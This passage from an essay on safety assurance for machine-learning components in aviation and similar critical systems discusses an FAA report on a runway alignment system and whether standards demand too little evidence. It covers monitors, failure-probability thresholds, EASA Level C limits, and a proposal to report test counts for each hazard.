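Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) attempt a Level A argument in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. They organise the argument around three properties: the requirements describe what is really needed (intent), the system meets them in foreseeable conditions (correctness), and anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). Innocuity is probably the hardest to show for a network, because nobody can list everything it has learned. The design uses cameras on the nose and both wings, which protects against a broken camera but not against fog that obscures all three views. Paul and colleagues consider the approach promising but say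 it needs further work.

### Do the standards ask too little, or too much?

There is a good case that regulators and safety standards require too little evidence. Developers choose the measures and the acceptable levels, and "appropriate" robustness could mean almost anything. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the older tradition that engineers should understand a critical component almost completely. They consider this infeasible for learned components, and would surround them with simpler systems that limit the damage. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, also holds that monitors must limit AI systems. This works well for locating a runway, because a monitor can check the answer against a map. But a monitor that checks whether a car has missed a pedestrian has to detect pedestrians itself, so it may need another neural network.

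Other researchers argue that proving a complex robot or car safe in every situation is impractical. They want developers to prove instead that the overall failure probability is below a threshold, and to keep lowering it. This would give regulators a number, but the proof would depend on how often each situation occurs in use, which is hardest to know for rare situations.

The Level C limit suggests that EASA and the industry committee partly accept both positions. They ask for evidence that developers can mostly supply, and exclude uses for which that evidence would be too weak. A universal pass mark for robustness would probably not help, because a model's ability to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255 is weak evidence that it can handle glare or snow.

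Requiring developers to report results for each known hazard, and the number of independent tests behind them, would be more useful. EASA (2026) already suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". A developer could truthfully answer yes after only 30 tests in fog. Reporting the number of tests would show how weak that evidence is, and developers already have the figures.
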